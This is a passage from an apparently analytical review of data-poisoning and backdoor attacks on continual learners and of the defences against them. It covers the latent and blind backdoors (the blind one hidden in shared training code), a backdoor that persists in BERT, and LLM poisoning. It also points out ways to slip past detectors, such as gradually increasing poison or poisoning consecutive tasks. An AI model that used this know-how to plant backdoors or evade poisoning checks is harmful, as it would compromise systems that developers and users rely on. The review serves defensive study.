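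These estimates depend heavily on a single false alarm. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean tasks would still have about a 5% chance of flagging at most one of 45. Pawlak and colleagues also chose the 90th percentile as the best of five thresholds on the same tasks they used to score it, so its advantage over the largest angle may be overstated.

### Rolling back costs a whole task

Pawlak and colleagues report how often the test is right, but not how accurate a learner that used it would be. Their earlier results allow a rough estimate. If the trainer skipped the fourth of the six CIFAR-100 tasks, LwF would score zero on that task and its final average would fall from 48.8% to 38.5%. Accepting the poison left the average at 39.1% under BASE and 39.9% under BAIT.

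So a rollback may not raise average accuracy. The real figure would probably be a little higher than 38.5%, since the model would have fewer classes to confuse and one task fewer to forget. The rollback does spare the earlier tasks the loss of about 13 points that BASE would have caused, and the trainer can also order a clean replacement for the missing task. A false alarm loses the same 10 points and saves nothing, so using the 75th-percentile threshold, which threw out a fifth of the clean tasks, would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

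### What else could move the network?

The test doesn't distinguish poisoned tasks from clean tasks with unfamiliar data. All the clean tasks in the evaluation came from CIFAR-100, and the reference task had ten classes, like the tasks it was compared with. An honest supplier might well trigger an alarm by delivering night-time photographs after a series of daytime ones.

An earlier attack can also make the test unreliable. Hu and Duan point out that a large change in the weights may come from a clean task repairing the damage done by earlier poisoned ones. Their own detection method, explained in the next section, compares successive updates for this reason. If the attacker compromised the reference task, the threshold would probably be too high.

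Pawlak and colleagues ran the detector only against their own attacks, and nobody has tried it on PACOL or BrainWash. PACOL alters a few per cent of a task's images, so its effect on an average over all the images may be too small to notice. BrainWash alters every image and should be easier to spot. However, its attacker has the victim's weights and could look for noise that harms the old tasks while keeping the detector's measured angle small.

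### Training on a decoy

Pawlak and colleagues note that previously proposed defences for continual learners dealt only with backdoors. One of these is by Umer and Polikar, who also designed the faint frame around the digits described earlier. Umer's doctoral dissertation (2023) and a 2024 journal article, both titled *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, describe a defence that doesn't look for poison.

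The attacker has to keep the backdoor's mark faint so that people won't see it. The defender doesn't need to hide anything, so during training they teach the model a plainly visible random pattern as a decoy, intending this stronger signal to overpower the attacker's. The aim is for the model to classify even the attacker's marked images correctly. The defender doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker is targeting, or the mark's shape, size or position.

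In tests on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the decoy made continual learners considerably more robust to backdoors. All the learners replayed either stored or generated examples, so the tests don't cover a model that relies on a penalty alone.

There is no evidence that the decoy works on feature noise, and there is good reason to doubt it, because PACOL and BrainWash lower accuracy on ordinary test images, which have no mark for a decoy to overpower.

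### Clustering each class

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious images and keeps no images from earlier tasks. It freezes a large image network that someone else has already trained, then adds a small module, called an expert, for each task. The trainer freezes each expert once its task is over.

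To find poisoned images, the trainer uses the frozen network to turn each image into features, then divides each class into two clusters. Images with the same backdoor mark should resemble one another more than clean images of the class do, so the trainer sets aside the more compact cluster and keeps the other. If the two clusters are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, the trainer keeps both.

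Some of the images set aside will be clean, so the trainer uses the experts to predict a label for each one and takes an image back if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a typical image with that label. At test time, the system finds the class average nearest to the new image and uses the expert for that class's task.

The attacker in these tests marked 5% of the images in every task and changed their labels. In the test on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, the mark was a small white square in the corner. With the defence on, the finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 0.07% of marked test images. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.9%, compared with 93.2% after training without poison. When Lin and colleagues switched the defence off but kept the experts, the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time. Clustering alone reduced this to 0.14%.

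The comparison with other methods is less convincing. GEM, which stores old examples but has no defence against backdoors, already held the same attack to a 2.45% success rate, with 75.3% accuracy on clean images. The new method also trained for six passes through each task, while the other methods were set to train for one. The main results come from a single run.

The labels may have made detection too easy as well. Before clustering, the trainer sets aside every image whose label doesn't belong to the current task. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the attacker relabelled all the marked images as class 0, which appears only in the first of the five tasks. In the other four tasks, checking labels against the permitted classes would find every marked image. If the main experiments also used a fixed target class, this check may account for much of the method's success at detection.

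Lin and colleagues tested only backdoors with changed labels. They acknowledge that the clustering may work less well if the network's features for poisoned images stay close to those for clean ones, or if the attacker designs the poison to evade it. PACOL's images share no mark, so there is no obvious reason for them to form a compact cluster. If every image in a class is blurred, there is no clean cluster to keep, so the procedure would split the class by some other difference and keep either all of the blurred images or the more varied part.

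The frozen network might still protect old tasks from feature noise, even if the clustering missed it. Training on a new task can't change the old experts or the shared layers that BrainWash attacks. The remaining weak point is the choice of expert, because noise that shifted a new class's average towards an old class could send old images to the wrong expert. Nobody has tested whether an attacker can do this.

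## Which attacks can be defended against in principle?

Researchers usually test a defence against one or two attacks, and a defence that stops those may fail against others. Hu and Duan (ICML 2026) ask more generally which attacks a learner can withstand, whatever noise the attacker designs, if the learner controls only the penalty on changes to its weights. An attack counts as defensible if the learner can guarantee that its excess risk shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Excess risk is the model's extra loss compared with the best single set of weights for all the tasks.

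### The rules of the game

Hu and Duan set this up as a zero-sum game, in which the trainer loses whatever the attacker gains. For each task $t$, the trainer chooses a penalty and the attacker chooses how to change the data. Training then turns the old weights $w_{t-1}$ into new ones:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\Big[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big].$$

$L_t$ is the loss on the new data, including any poison. The matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty resists each change in the weights. EWC uses only the diagonal entries of $H_t$, one for each weight. The other entries let the trainer penalise changes to particular combinations of weights.

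The attacker has the current model and the new data, and may change inputs, labels or both. A budget $M$ limits the expected sum of squared changes in a task, so an attacker could use all of $M$ on a few values, whereas the noise bound ε limits each value separately.

Attacks differ in three ways:

- **Number of tasks.** An attack is infrequent if the attacker poisons a fixed number of tasks, $K$, however long the sequence gets. It is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, $T$.
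- **Size.** An attack is bounded if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast.
- **Average.** An attack is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, given everything the attacker knows when choosing them. Adding 3 to every label is a shift. Tossing a coin to decide whether to add 3 to every label or subtract 3 isn't, because both directions are equally likely.

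These definitions describe what happens as the sequence grows, so they can't classify a single finite attack. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be a fixed number or a fixed share. The paper's main results are:

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the noise | Average | Can the trainer guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Not shifted | No |
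| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Yes, by detecting and rejecting tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Yes, and a better penalty should speed up learning |

### How changes in the data move the weights

To find the worst attack, Hu and Duan estimate how far a small change in the data, $\delta_t$, moves the trained weights:

$$\Delta w_t\approx-\,(Q_t+H_t)^{-1}\,G_t\,\delta_t .$$

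The matrix $G_t$ describes how the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes with each data value, so $G_t\delta_t$ is the change in the gradient caused by the data change $\delta_t$. The curvature of the new task's loss, $Q_t$, and the penalty, $H_t$, both limit how far this moves the weights.

In an example with one weight $w$, the model predicts $wx$ and the loss is half the squared error. The weight starts at 1, and the new sample has input 1 and label 1, so $Q$ and $G$ both equal 1. If the attacker raises the input to 1.1, the formula predicts that the weight changes by −0.1 without a penalty and by −0.05 with $H=1$. The true changes are −0.091 and −0.050.

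The resulting harm is about $\tfrac12\,\Delta w_t^\top P_t\,\Delta w_t$, where $P_t$ is the sum of the curvatures of all the tasks so far. Both the harm and the budget grow with the square of the noise, so the harm per unit of budget is constant within each direction. The best attack therefore concentrates on the most sensitive direction. For example, if one unit of budget raises the loss by 4 in that direction and by 1 in another, splitting the unit evenly between them raises the loss by only 2.5.

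The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the noise or with how far the weights move. Hu and Duan argue that these terms are small in very large networks, whose weights move little during training. That argument is weakest for strong attacks, which are designed to move the weights far.

### Attacks that no penalty can defeat

The impossibility theorem covers frequent attacks that are either shifted or unbounded. Hu and Duan prove it with a model that has a single weight, where each task supplies one noisy measurement of the true value $w^*$. Training then takes a weighted average of the old weight and the new measurement:

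$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\,(w^*+\text{ordinary noise}+\text{poison}).$$

The number $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 1.

Suppose the true value is 1 and the attacker adds 3 to every measurement. If the penalty lets the model move away from its arbitrary starting weight, the weight approaches 4. If the penalty is strong enough to prevent this, the model never fully corrects its starting error, so it would also fail on clean data.

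The poison works because measurements that average 4 are exactly what the trainer would see if the true value were 4 and nobody had interfered. The attack therefore defeats every learner that relies on these data alone, including joint training. To defend against it, the trainer needs outside information, such as a few measurements from a trusted source.

Defense is harder when tasks genuinely change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) discusses systems that monitor a data stream for genuine changes. An attacker can cause a false alarm by imitating a change while the data are stable, or add samples that contradict a genuine change while it is happening.

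The proof for unbounded noise without a shift relies on a limit to how much averaging can reduce noise. The average of $T$ measurements whose noise has variance $M$ has an expected squared error of about $M/T$, and once the model has forgotten its starting weight, no choice of penalties can reduce the attack's contribution below this level. The error falls to 0.01 after 10,000 tasks if $M$ stays at 100, but it never falls if $M$ grows in proportion to $T$.

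An attack can be "indefensible" in this sense and still do little damage. A shift of 3 in every task leaves a squared error of 9, but a shift of 0.01 leaves only 0.0001. The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero error in the long run, but a trainer may be satisfied with a small error.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) pursue that weaker goal in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* by calculating an upper limit on the average harm from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts to it. Each sample has a fixed chance of being poisoned, so the attack never stops. The trainer can choose settings that balance performance on clean data against this limit. So far, they have made the calculation practical for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes.

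In both parts of the impossibility proof, the attacker poisons every task. Hu and Duan make a broader claim in their abstract, that no defence succeeds against an attacker who poisons "a linear proportion of tasks", which could mean a tenth of them. If the attacker shifts only a tenth of the measurements by 3, a plain average is off by 0.3, but the proof doesn't show whether a trainer could do better by rejecting unusual tasks.

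### Comparing each task with the one before

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the trainer can try to find and reject them. The size of a weight change doesn't reliably show which tasks are poisoned, because a clean task may also cause a large change by repairing earlier damage. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification avoids this problem by using two successive updates to cancel out the effect of the earlier weights.

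With one weight, the method works out where each task was trying to move the model. Suppose every update takes the weight halfway to the task's own optimum, the value that fits its data best. The optimum is then the old weight plus twice the change. Subtracting one task's optimum from the next gives the score

$$d_t=\big|\,2\,(w_t-w_{t-1})-(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\,\big| .$$

Let the clean optimum be 1, and suppose an earlier attack has left the weight at 5. The table compares two clean tasks with a clean task followed by one whose optimum the attacker has moved to 4:

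| Next two tasks | Starting weight | After one task | After both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean, then poisoned | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The score equals the distance between the two optima, whatever the starting weight. A test based only on movement would get this case wrong, because the poisoned task moves the weight by 0.5, while a clean task in its place moves it by 1. The largest movement, 2, comes from the clean task that starts the repair.

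With many weights, the trainer can do the same using matrices calculated from the curvatures and penalties. These matrices remove the influence of $w_{t-2}$ and limit the comparison to directions that both tasks provide information about. Storing the full matrices takes a lot of memory. For the final layer in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which has about 77,000 weights, they contain almost 18 billion numbers. Keeping only the diagonals reduces this to a few hundred thousand.

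The trainer can't tell from a high score which of the two tasks is poisoned, so it discards both updates and returns to $w_{t-2}$. In an isolated attack, the trainer therefore also loses at least one clean task.

### What the K²/T bound promises

Hu and Duan prove that the final squared error of the weights is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2}{q\,T},$$

where $q$ is the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean sequence. The trainer uses a penalty from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, which adds up the curvatures of all the earlier tasks and is closely related to EWC. For linear models without an attacker, Zhao and colleagues proved that the resulting error is of the same order as the error of joint training. With one weight and equally informative tasks, their penalty produces a running average, apart from a small correction.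 The tenth task moves the weight about a tenth of the way to its optimum.

The alarm threshold grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so a poisoned task can shift its own optimum by on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ without being detected. Each task has a weight of about $1/T$ in the final average, so $K$ such tasks can together move the model by about $K/\sqrt{T}$. Squaring this gives the $K^2/T$ in the bound.

The bound is useful only for long sequences. Leaving out the constants and $q$, it is 0.1 for ten poisoned tasks out of 1,000, but 1 for ten out of 100. The threshold is also very loose, because it has to work for any ordinary noise with a known variance. In the one-weight model with a noise variance of 1, 100 tasks and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the trainer would tolerate scores up to 63, although a threshold of about 5 would be enough if the noise followed a bell curve. Hu and Duan derive a tighter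 threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values. They state that this threshold allows the number of poisoned tasks to grow, as long as that number grows more slowly than $T$.

The proof appears to have two weaknesses. It limits attacks that would escape detection whatever the next task was, because the attacker can't see that task in advance, but the trainer gets only one next task. A large attack might also go undetected if the neighbouring tasks carried little information about the weights it affected.

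The other weakness is to several poisoned tasks in a row, because the score compares neighbouring tasks, and two poisoned in the same way look consistent with each other. Suppose the weight is at the clean optimum of 1, and the attacker moves the optimum of three successive tasks to 4. The first poisoned task scores 3 against the clean task before it, so the trainer discards the updates from both tasks and returns to 1. As the algorithm is written, this leaves only one stored model, and a score requires two. The second poisoned task therefore moves the weight to 2.5 without a check. The third moves it to 3.25 and scores 0, because its optimum matches the previous task's. When a clean task follows, the score rises to 3 again, but the trainer rolls back only to 2.5, which leaves one poisoned update in the model.

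Later clean tasks would gradually dilute that update, but an attacker with an unlimited budget could make it as large as necessary. The proof covers the effect of one poisoned task at a time and doesn't cover this case. A trainer could probably fix this by keeping a summary of the last accepted task to compare against after a rollback.

### Spreading protection over the sensitive directions

Rejecting tasks doesn't help when nearly all of them are poisoned. But if the label noise is bounded and has no shift, the trainer may not need to reject any, because the noise averages out over time. An attacker can still slow learning by concentrating all the noise in the most sensitive direction. In their robust feature defence, Hu and Duan choose the penalty to make this attack less effective.

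For a linear model, they treat each direction in the space of weights separately. Let $g_j$ measure how much information a task's data carry about direction $j$, and let $h_j$ be the penalty in that direction on the same scale. Each unit of attack budget spent there adds

$$s_j=\frac{g_j}{(g_j+h_j)^2}$$

to the squared error of the weights. The defence selects a protected set of directions and sets their penalties so that $s_j$ is the same in all of them. The attacker then has no single weak point to aim at.

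A made-up example with two directions shows what this achieves. The data carry a lot of information about one direction ($g=100$) and little about the other ($g=1$). Before the task, the expected squared error is 1 in each direction. Ordinary label noise has variance 1, and the attack budget is 10. Applying the published formulas to the first task gives:

| | Well-measured direction | Poorly measured direction |
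|---|---|---|
| Information, $g$ | 100 | 1 |
| EWC-like penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Added error per unit of budget | 0.0098 | 0.25 |
| Robust penalty | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Added error per unit of budget | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |

Under the EWC-like penalty from Zhao and colleagues, the attacker uses the whole budget on the poorly measured direction. The total error rises from 2 to 3.0, so training makes the model worse. With the robust penalty, the error falls to 0.93. But the robust penalty lets the model move only a tenth of the way to the new task's optimum in the poorly measured direction, compared with half of the way under the EWC-like penalty. Without an attack, the error is 0.83 under the robust penalty and only 0.51 under the EWC-like one.

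Hu and Duan also compare how fast the error falls over many tasks. Leaving out ordinary noise, their bounds on the error caused by the attack are

$$\text{EWC-like: }\max_j\frac{M}{T\,g_j},\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\frac{M}{T\,\big(\sum_j f_j\sqrt{g_j}\big)^2}.$$

The sum is over the protected directions, and $f_j$ is the share of their remaining error that lies in direction $j$. The EWC-like bound depends only on the worst direction, while the robust bound uses a weighted average. In the example, the EWC-like bound is $M/T$, and the robust bound would be $M/(30T)$ if each direction had half of the remaining error.

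That advantage can't last if every task carries the same information. Under the robust penalty, the error shrinks faster in the well-measured direction, so almost all of the remaining error ends up in the other direction. The weighted average then approaches that direction's value, and the robust bound approaches $M/T$ too.

No other penalty could do better in the long run. If the attacker always adds Gaussian noise to the poorly measured direction, the trainer has $T$ measurements of it, each with variance $M+1$, and even the best estimate has an error of about $(M+1)/T$. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the protected set stays fixed and the shares converge. In a steady sequence of tasks, the defence should therefore help mainly at the beginning, when the EWC-like penalty underestimates how noisy the data are.

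The bounds also measure error in the weights, not accuracy. Weight directions that the data barely constrain often have little effect on predictions for similar data, so greatly reducing the error in those directions may hardly change how many images the model classifies correctly.

### What the experiments tested

Hu and Duan tested both defences on the 100-task image sequences described earlier. They used a frozen vision transformer (a large image network) for CIFAR-100 and a small network trained from scratch for CIFAR-10. In the test of task-to-task verification, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks, and the trainer detected all ten on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defended model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without an attack. The undefended model's accuracy gave no clear sign of the poisoning on that dataset, but the scores rose sharply.

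However, the CIFAR-100 attack was easy to detect. Adding 10 to each of 768 features in 500 images gives a sum of squared changes of 38.4 million, which is 19,200 times the budget of 2,000 in the paper's test of frequent attacks. In describing the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hu and Duan don't say what the attacker did to the images. The results therefore don't show how small an attack the score can detect. Hu and Duan also don't report a false-alarm rate.

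The trainer also used a different rule from the one in the proof, raising an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. This rule doesn't require knowing the noise variance or the number of tasks in advance, but it has no guarantee. It may also become less sensitive after an attack. If normal scores are around 1 and one of the last five was 10, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 7. An attacker might exploit this by increasing the poison gradually.

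The CIFAR-10 experiment, as described, also used a different rollback from the published algorithm. The trainer returned to the model from just before the current task, whereas the algorithm goes back two tasks. Either version does little harm here because all the tasks share the same classes, unlike in the rollback example of the previous section.

Random attacks rarely test the weakness to repeated poisoning. If an attacker picks ten of 100 tasks at random, the ten include three in a row only about 7% of the time. A deliberate attacker could choose three in a row.

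Hu and Duan tested the robust feature defence against an attacker who could poison all 100 CIFAR-100 tasks. It learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC. They also ran 500 simulations of a linear model with eight weights, ten tasks and very uneven information across directions. The error fell faster with their penalty than with the EWC-like one. This is consistent with the expectation that the defence helps early on, but ten tasks are too few to confirm a lasting advantage.

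### The guarantees do not cover feature noise

The game allows the attacker to change inputs, but the proofs of both defences assume that the attacker changes only the labels. They also assume that the model is linear and that one set of true weights fits every task. The main attacks in this field, however, change the inputs and leave the labels correct.

The difference matters because noise in labels averages out, while noise in inputs can cause a lasting error. Take a one-weight model whose clean sample has input 1 and label 1, so the correct weight is 1. The attacker makes two copies with inputs 0.5 and 1.5, both still labelled 1, and tosses a coin to decide which copy gets which change. The noise is bounded and averages zero, but the weight that fits the two copies best is

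$$\frac{0.5+1.5}{0.5^2+1.5^2}=0.8 .$$

If the attacker does this in every task, each task pulls the model towards 0.8, and more tasks don't bring it back to 1. This effect is called regression dilution. The table of results lists attacks that are frequent, bounded and not shifted as defensible. This attack is all three, so that guarantee doesn't extend to feature noise. The crafted noise in the earlier two-weight example also averaged zero over its two copies, and it reversed the model's old prediction.

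The impossibility result, by contrast, probably extends to feature noise. If the attacker changes the input from 1 to 1.25 in every task and keeps the label at 1, the data look exactly like clean data for a true weight of 0.8, so a trainer with no other source of information couldn't tell the difference.

The general formula for the task-to-task verification score includes changes to inputs, at least small ones, and the CIFAR-100 test shows that very large changes to features can trigger an alarm. But the formal threshold and the $K^2/T$ bound apply only to poisoned labels.

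The assumption of one shared solution is also a poor fit for tasks that bring new classes. In the one-weight model, two clean tasks with optima of 1 and 4 get a score of 3, the same as a clean task followed by a poisoned one. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption in a setting without attackers. They expect their results to hold, with some extra error, if the true weights differ slightly between tasks, but warn that continual learning might not work at all if the weights differ a lot. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) analyses linear models whose tasks have different true weights, and derives the best strength for a uniform penalty. It considers only ordinary label noise, so a natural next step would be to add an attacker.

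A different kind of defence can already guarantee some protection against altered inputs. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) trains a separate model on the data from each period and takes a vote among the most recent models. The guarantee depends on how long an attack lasts, and it holds whatever the attacker does to the data in that time. Suppose 24 models are each trained on one month's data, and 20 predict one answer while four predict another. An attack lasting seven months can change at most seven votes, so the original answer still wins by at least 13 to 11.

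The method was tested on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, with 41 categories and monthly updates. With 24 one-month models, it guaranteed that attacks lasting up to six to nine months couldn't change its correct answers for a sizable share of the test headlines. It lost little accuracy, although a single model trained on the latest month scored only 54.1%.

This voting method requires keeping the old models, but not the old data. The models must also all be trained on the same classes. If each task adds ten new classes, a model trained on one task can't recognise classes from the others, so voting can't protect a class that appeared only in a poisoned task.

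## How realistic are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Researchers ran all the attacks described so far as experiments on their own models. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. How much the attacks matter in practice depends on whether an attacker could get the access required and make the changes unnoticed.

### What each attacker needs

Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier attacks with their own by the data and model access each one needs. The table below leaves out the two attacks that change labels and adds more recent work, the share of images altered and the size of the changes. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) describes the attack in the last row, a backdoor that keeps every label correct.

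| Attack | Old tasks' data | Current model | New task's data | Images altered | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | all tasks | yes | yes | whole task | 0.2 |
| Li and Ditzler | target task | yes | yes | 5–20% of every later task | 0.1 |
| Liu and Ditzler | target task, or similar images | yes, or a substitute | yes | 1–5% of two tasks | 0.06 or 0.1 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | usually the whole task | 0.1 or 0.3 |
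| Pawlak and colleagues | no | no | yes | every image in half or all of the classes | blur or another distortion |
| Kluss and Bunzel (pixel attacks) | no | a copy | yes | under half of a task on average | about 0.11 if spread evenly |
| Hu and Duan | no | yes | yes | ten tasks in 100, or all of them | changes to features, not pixels |
| Nguyen and colleagues | no | no | one class | up to 25 images | 0.06 |

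The two attacks that can make a model forget part of an old task by altering 5% of the new data both need images from the old task, or similar ones. Attackers without such images usually alter much more of the new data. The backdoor attack needs few images and no old data, but the attacker must also mark the pictures that the finished model classifies.

### Would anyone see the noise?

Noise bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 allow each pixel to change by about 26, 51 and 77 of 255 brightness steps, while research on test-time attacks commonly allows 8. Because energy grows with the square of the change, noise that uses its whole bound has about 10 times as much energy at 0.1 as at 8 steps, and about 90 times as much at 0.3.

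Whether a person would notice the change also depends on the picture. A change of 51 steps would show up as grey speckle on the plain black backgrounds of the digit images, but grass or gravel would hide it better. CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide and look blocky when enlarged, so an inspector might not expect a clean picture. The inspector also has no clean copy for comparison, and would probably attribute grain in every file from a supplier to a bad camera.

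Inspectors often check only a sample. If 1% of a task's images are altered, someone who opens 100 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one altered image. They would still have to recognise that it was altered, and someone checking only the labels would find nothing wrong.

The backdoor is less well hidden than its small share of the data suggests. Its 25 images make up only 0.1% of one of the two collections that Nguyen and colleagues used and 0.5% of the other, but each collection has 200 classes, and all the altered images belong to one of them. These percentages imply that the attacker alters about a fifth of an average class in the first collection and nearly all of one in the second. In the first collection, an inspector who opened ten images from the attacker's class would have about a 90% chance of opening an altered one. But each pixel in that image would differ from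 the original by at most 16 steps, which is much harder to see than BrainWash's noise.

Blur is easy to see, but it could come from a dirty lens or a cheap camera. An honest supplier might therefore deliver the same data as an attacker, so the damage that Pawlak and colleagues measured also matters when nobody is attacking the model.

In many systems, nobody checks the data before the model learns from it. A home robot that learns each new room from its own camera would be of little use if a person had to approve every picture. Streaming data also often arrive too fast for people to check. Liu and Ditzler list sensor networks, financial markets, social networks and healthcare monitoring as sources of such data.

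### Who could supply a whole task?

A data vendor is the most plausible attacker, but the trainer decides whether to make a delivery one task, split it into several, or combine it with other deliveries. Pawlak and colleagues note that splitting a delivery might create further weaknesses, but they test only the case of one poisoned task.

Blur does much less harm when part of each class stays clean, so buying half of each class from a second supplier could be a cheap defence, as long as the two suppliers weren't working together. This would do less against PACOL, which needs to poison only a few per cent of a task's data.

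Someone with physical access to a robot could smear its lens or change the lighting. That might be enough for a blur attack, but not for BrainWash, which uses the model's weights to calculate separate noise for each picture. A BrainWash attacker would have to obtain the model and intercept the pictures between the camera and the trainer. Anyone with that much control over a robot could probably harm it more directly.

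Training on web data exposes models to many more attackers. Abbasi and colleagues argue that developers of very large models will need continual learning because they want to add recent web data but can't afford to go through the whole dataset repeatedly. By 2023, Carlini and colleagues had shown that poisoning a web-scale dataset could cost less than $60, according to Liu and Ditzler.

That price is for getting some bad samples into a very large collection. Blurring nearly every picture of a class would be much harder, because an attacker who publishes pictures can't stop the trainer from collecting clean ones elsewhere. Poisoning through the web therefore suits backdoors better, since they can work with a few hundred documents or a few dozen images. Resizing and compression might also weaken noise fitted to exact pixel values.

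An insider could get the model and the new data that BrainWash requires, but would often have simpler options. One is the attack by Sharshar and colleagues, which changes only which stored examples the learner replays. An insider could do this by tampering with priority flags or the seed of a random number generator. The attack doesn't apply to learners that store no examples, so keeping no old data removes this risk, though it creates others. Another option is to alter the training code, as in one of the backdoors described below.

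### Larger images and pretrained networks

The evidence that noise causes forgetting comes from experiments on small images. The largest in the main experiments were the 84-by-84-pixel photographs used to test BrainWash, and the attacked models were mostly modest networks trained from scratch.

Some evidence suggests that the damage persists on harder benchmarks. When Pawlak and colleagues moved from 32-pixel images to the 64-pixel photographs of Tiny ImageNet, blurring a whole task lowered LwF's final average accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%. This loss of 11.6 points is larger than on either CIFAR dataset. But the number of classes and the network also changed, and 64-pixel images are still much smaller than ordinary photographs.

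Pretrained networks may be harder to damage. In Hu and Duan's tests, accuracy was steadier with a frozen pretrained network and one trainable layer than with a small network trained from scratch. They credit the frozen layers, which could already extract useful features. But the attacker altered the features, not the pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how well a pretrained model withstands noisy pictures.

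BrainWash would at least affect less of the network, since training can't change frozen layers. Its noise could still affect the parts that remain trainable. Of the attacks in the table, only the backdoor was used to test this with altered pictures on a large pretrained network.

### Backdoors that survive later tasks

An ordinary backdoor tends to fade as a continual learner trains on new tasks. Guo and colleagues planted three existing kinds of backdoor, one of which kept the labels correct, in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and trained the victim model with LwF. The backdoors' success rates averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks but fell as training continued.

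Guo and colleagues designed two backdoors to last. For the one they call latent, the attacker controls the training of a single task, adds a mark to a small share of that task's images, and gives them a wrong label. To store the backdoor, the attacker finds the most important neurons using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which EWC also uses to measure importance, and adds a small value to their weights during training.

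These neurons change little during later training. In one test, their weights varied by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A penalty that protects important weights would probably help preserve the backdoor along with the old task.

In the LwF test, the latent backdoor succeeded 90% of the time on average. Across six continual learning methods, two networks and three image collections, its success rate never fell below 82%. The other version, called blind, did about as well. Its attacker hides a change to the loss calculation in shared training code and never sees the data. Guo and colleagues note that developers often reuse public code and models, and that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported over 600 million downloads in August 2023. Both attacks are therefore plausible, but a supplier of pictures could not carry out either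 one, and both change labels.

The backdoor by Nguyen and colleagues is much closer to the supplier's situation. The learners it attacks use a large pretrained image network and store no old examples. They learn prompts instead of retraining the network. Prompts are small sets of numbers that go into the network along with the image and affect its answer. Most of these learners choose a few suitable prompts for each image.

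The attacker supplies the pictures for one class and can't see the victim's model or anyone else's data, so they train a stand-in model on public pictures. They look for a faint pattern that makes the stand-in assign any picture to their class. To make the pattern last, they train the stand-in further, as the victim would on later tasks, adjust the pattern to the changed model, and repeat this for several rounds. Finally, they add the pattern to at most 25 of the pictures they supply.

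Nguyen and colleagues tested six prompt-based learners on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, with the attacker's class in the first task. When the classes were split into five tasks, the learners assigned at least 98% of marked test images to the attacker's class. With 20 tasks, the rate stayed above 93% for five learners and fell to 71% for CODA-Prompt, which mixes all its prompts instead of choosing a few. Accuracy on unmarked images changed by at most about one percentage point.

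Preparing the attack for later training made a large difference. On bird photographs, an earlier clean-label backdoor called Narcissus worked well at first but later lost much of its effect. Its final success rate against one learner, L2P, was about 14%, compared with almost 100% for the new attack.

The researchers also checked whether the poisoning was necessary. A pattern designed with the usual loss function fooled models trained without poisoned data between 34% and 97% of the time. It worked as an ordinary test-time attack, so poisoning the training data would have added little. With a different loss function, the rate on these clean models fell to zero.

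This attack adds a pattern to training inputs and leaves their labels correct. It needs no old data and works on large pretrained learners, but it doesn't cause forgetting. The attacker also has to add the pattern to the test images at three times its training strength, which can change a pixel by up to 48 brightness steps.

### Small changes are harder to define in text

Guo and colleagues also tried their latent backdoor on BERT, a pretrained language model. The model learned to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics over ten tasks. They added the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, to 10% of the hockey posts and labelled those posts "baseball". The backdoor succeeded 93.4% of the time on average and still worked 85% of the time after the last task. This shows that a backdoor can persist in a language model, but the attacker had to mislabel posts and control the training of one task.

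The experiments that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in much larger language models didn't train those models on a sequence of tasks without access to old data. Neither study tested whether slightly altered, correctly labelled text can make a language model forget.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records whether each attack's poisoned data would have to pass a human check of the labels, and whether the researchers tested if the poison survived further training. In a text version of BrainWash, the poisoned data would have to pass such a check and survive further training, and the attacker would have to create it without the old data.

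An attacker who supplies only text couldn't copy the pixel noise, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can go from 120 to 121. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that could change slightly, but the trainer's software calculates those numbers from the words, so the attacker can't set them freely. The attacker would have to replace, add or remove whole words or characters, and limit how many changed or how far the meaning shifted.

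Correct labels are also harder to define for large language models. An attacker can reword a newsgroup post without changing its separate topic label. But large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, so each word in the training text is the label for the words before it, and changing the text also changes the labels.

The newsgroup task would therefore be a good place to start. An attacker could reword posts without changing their topics, choosing the wordings that most reduce the model's accuracy on earlier topics.
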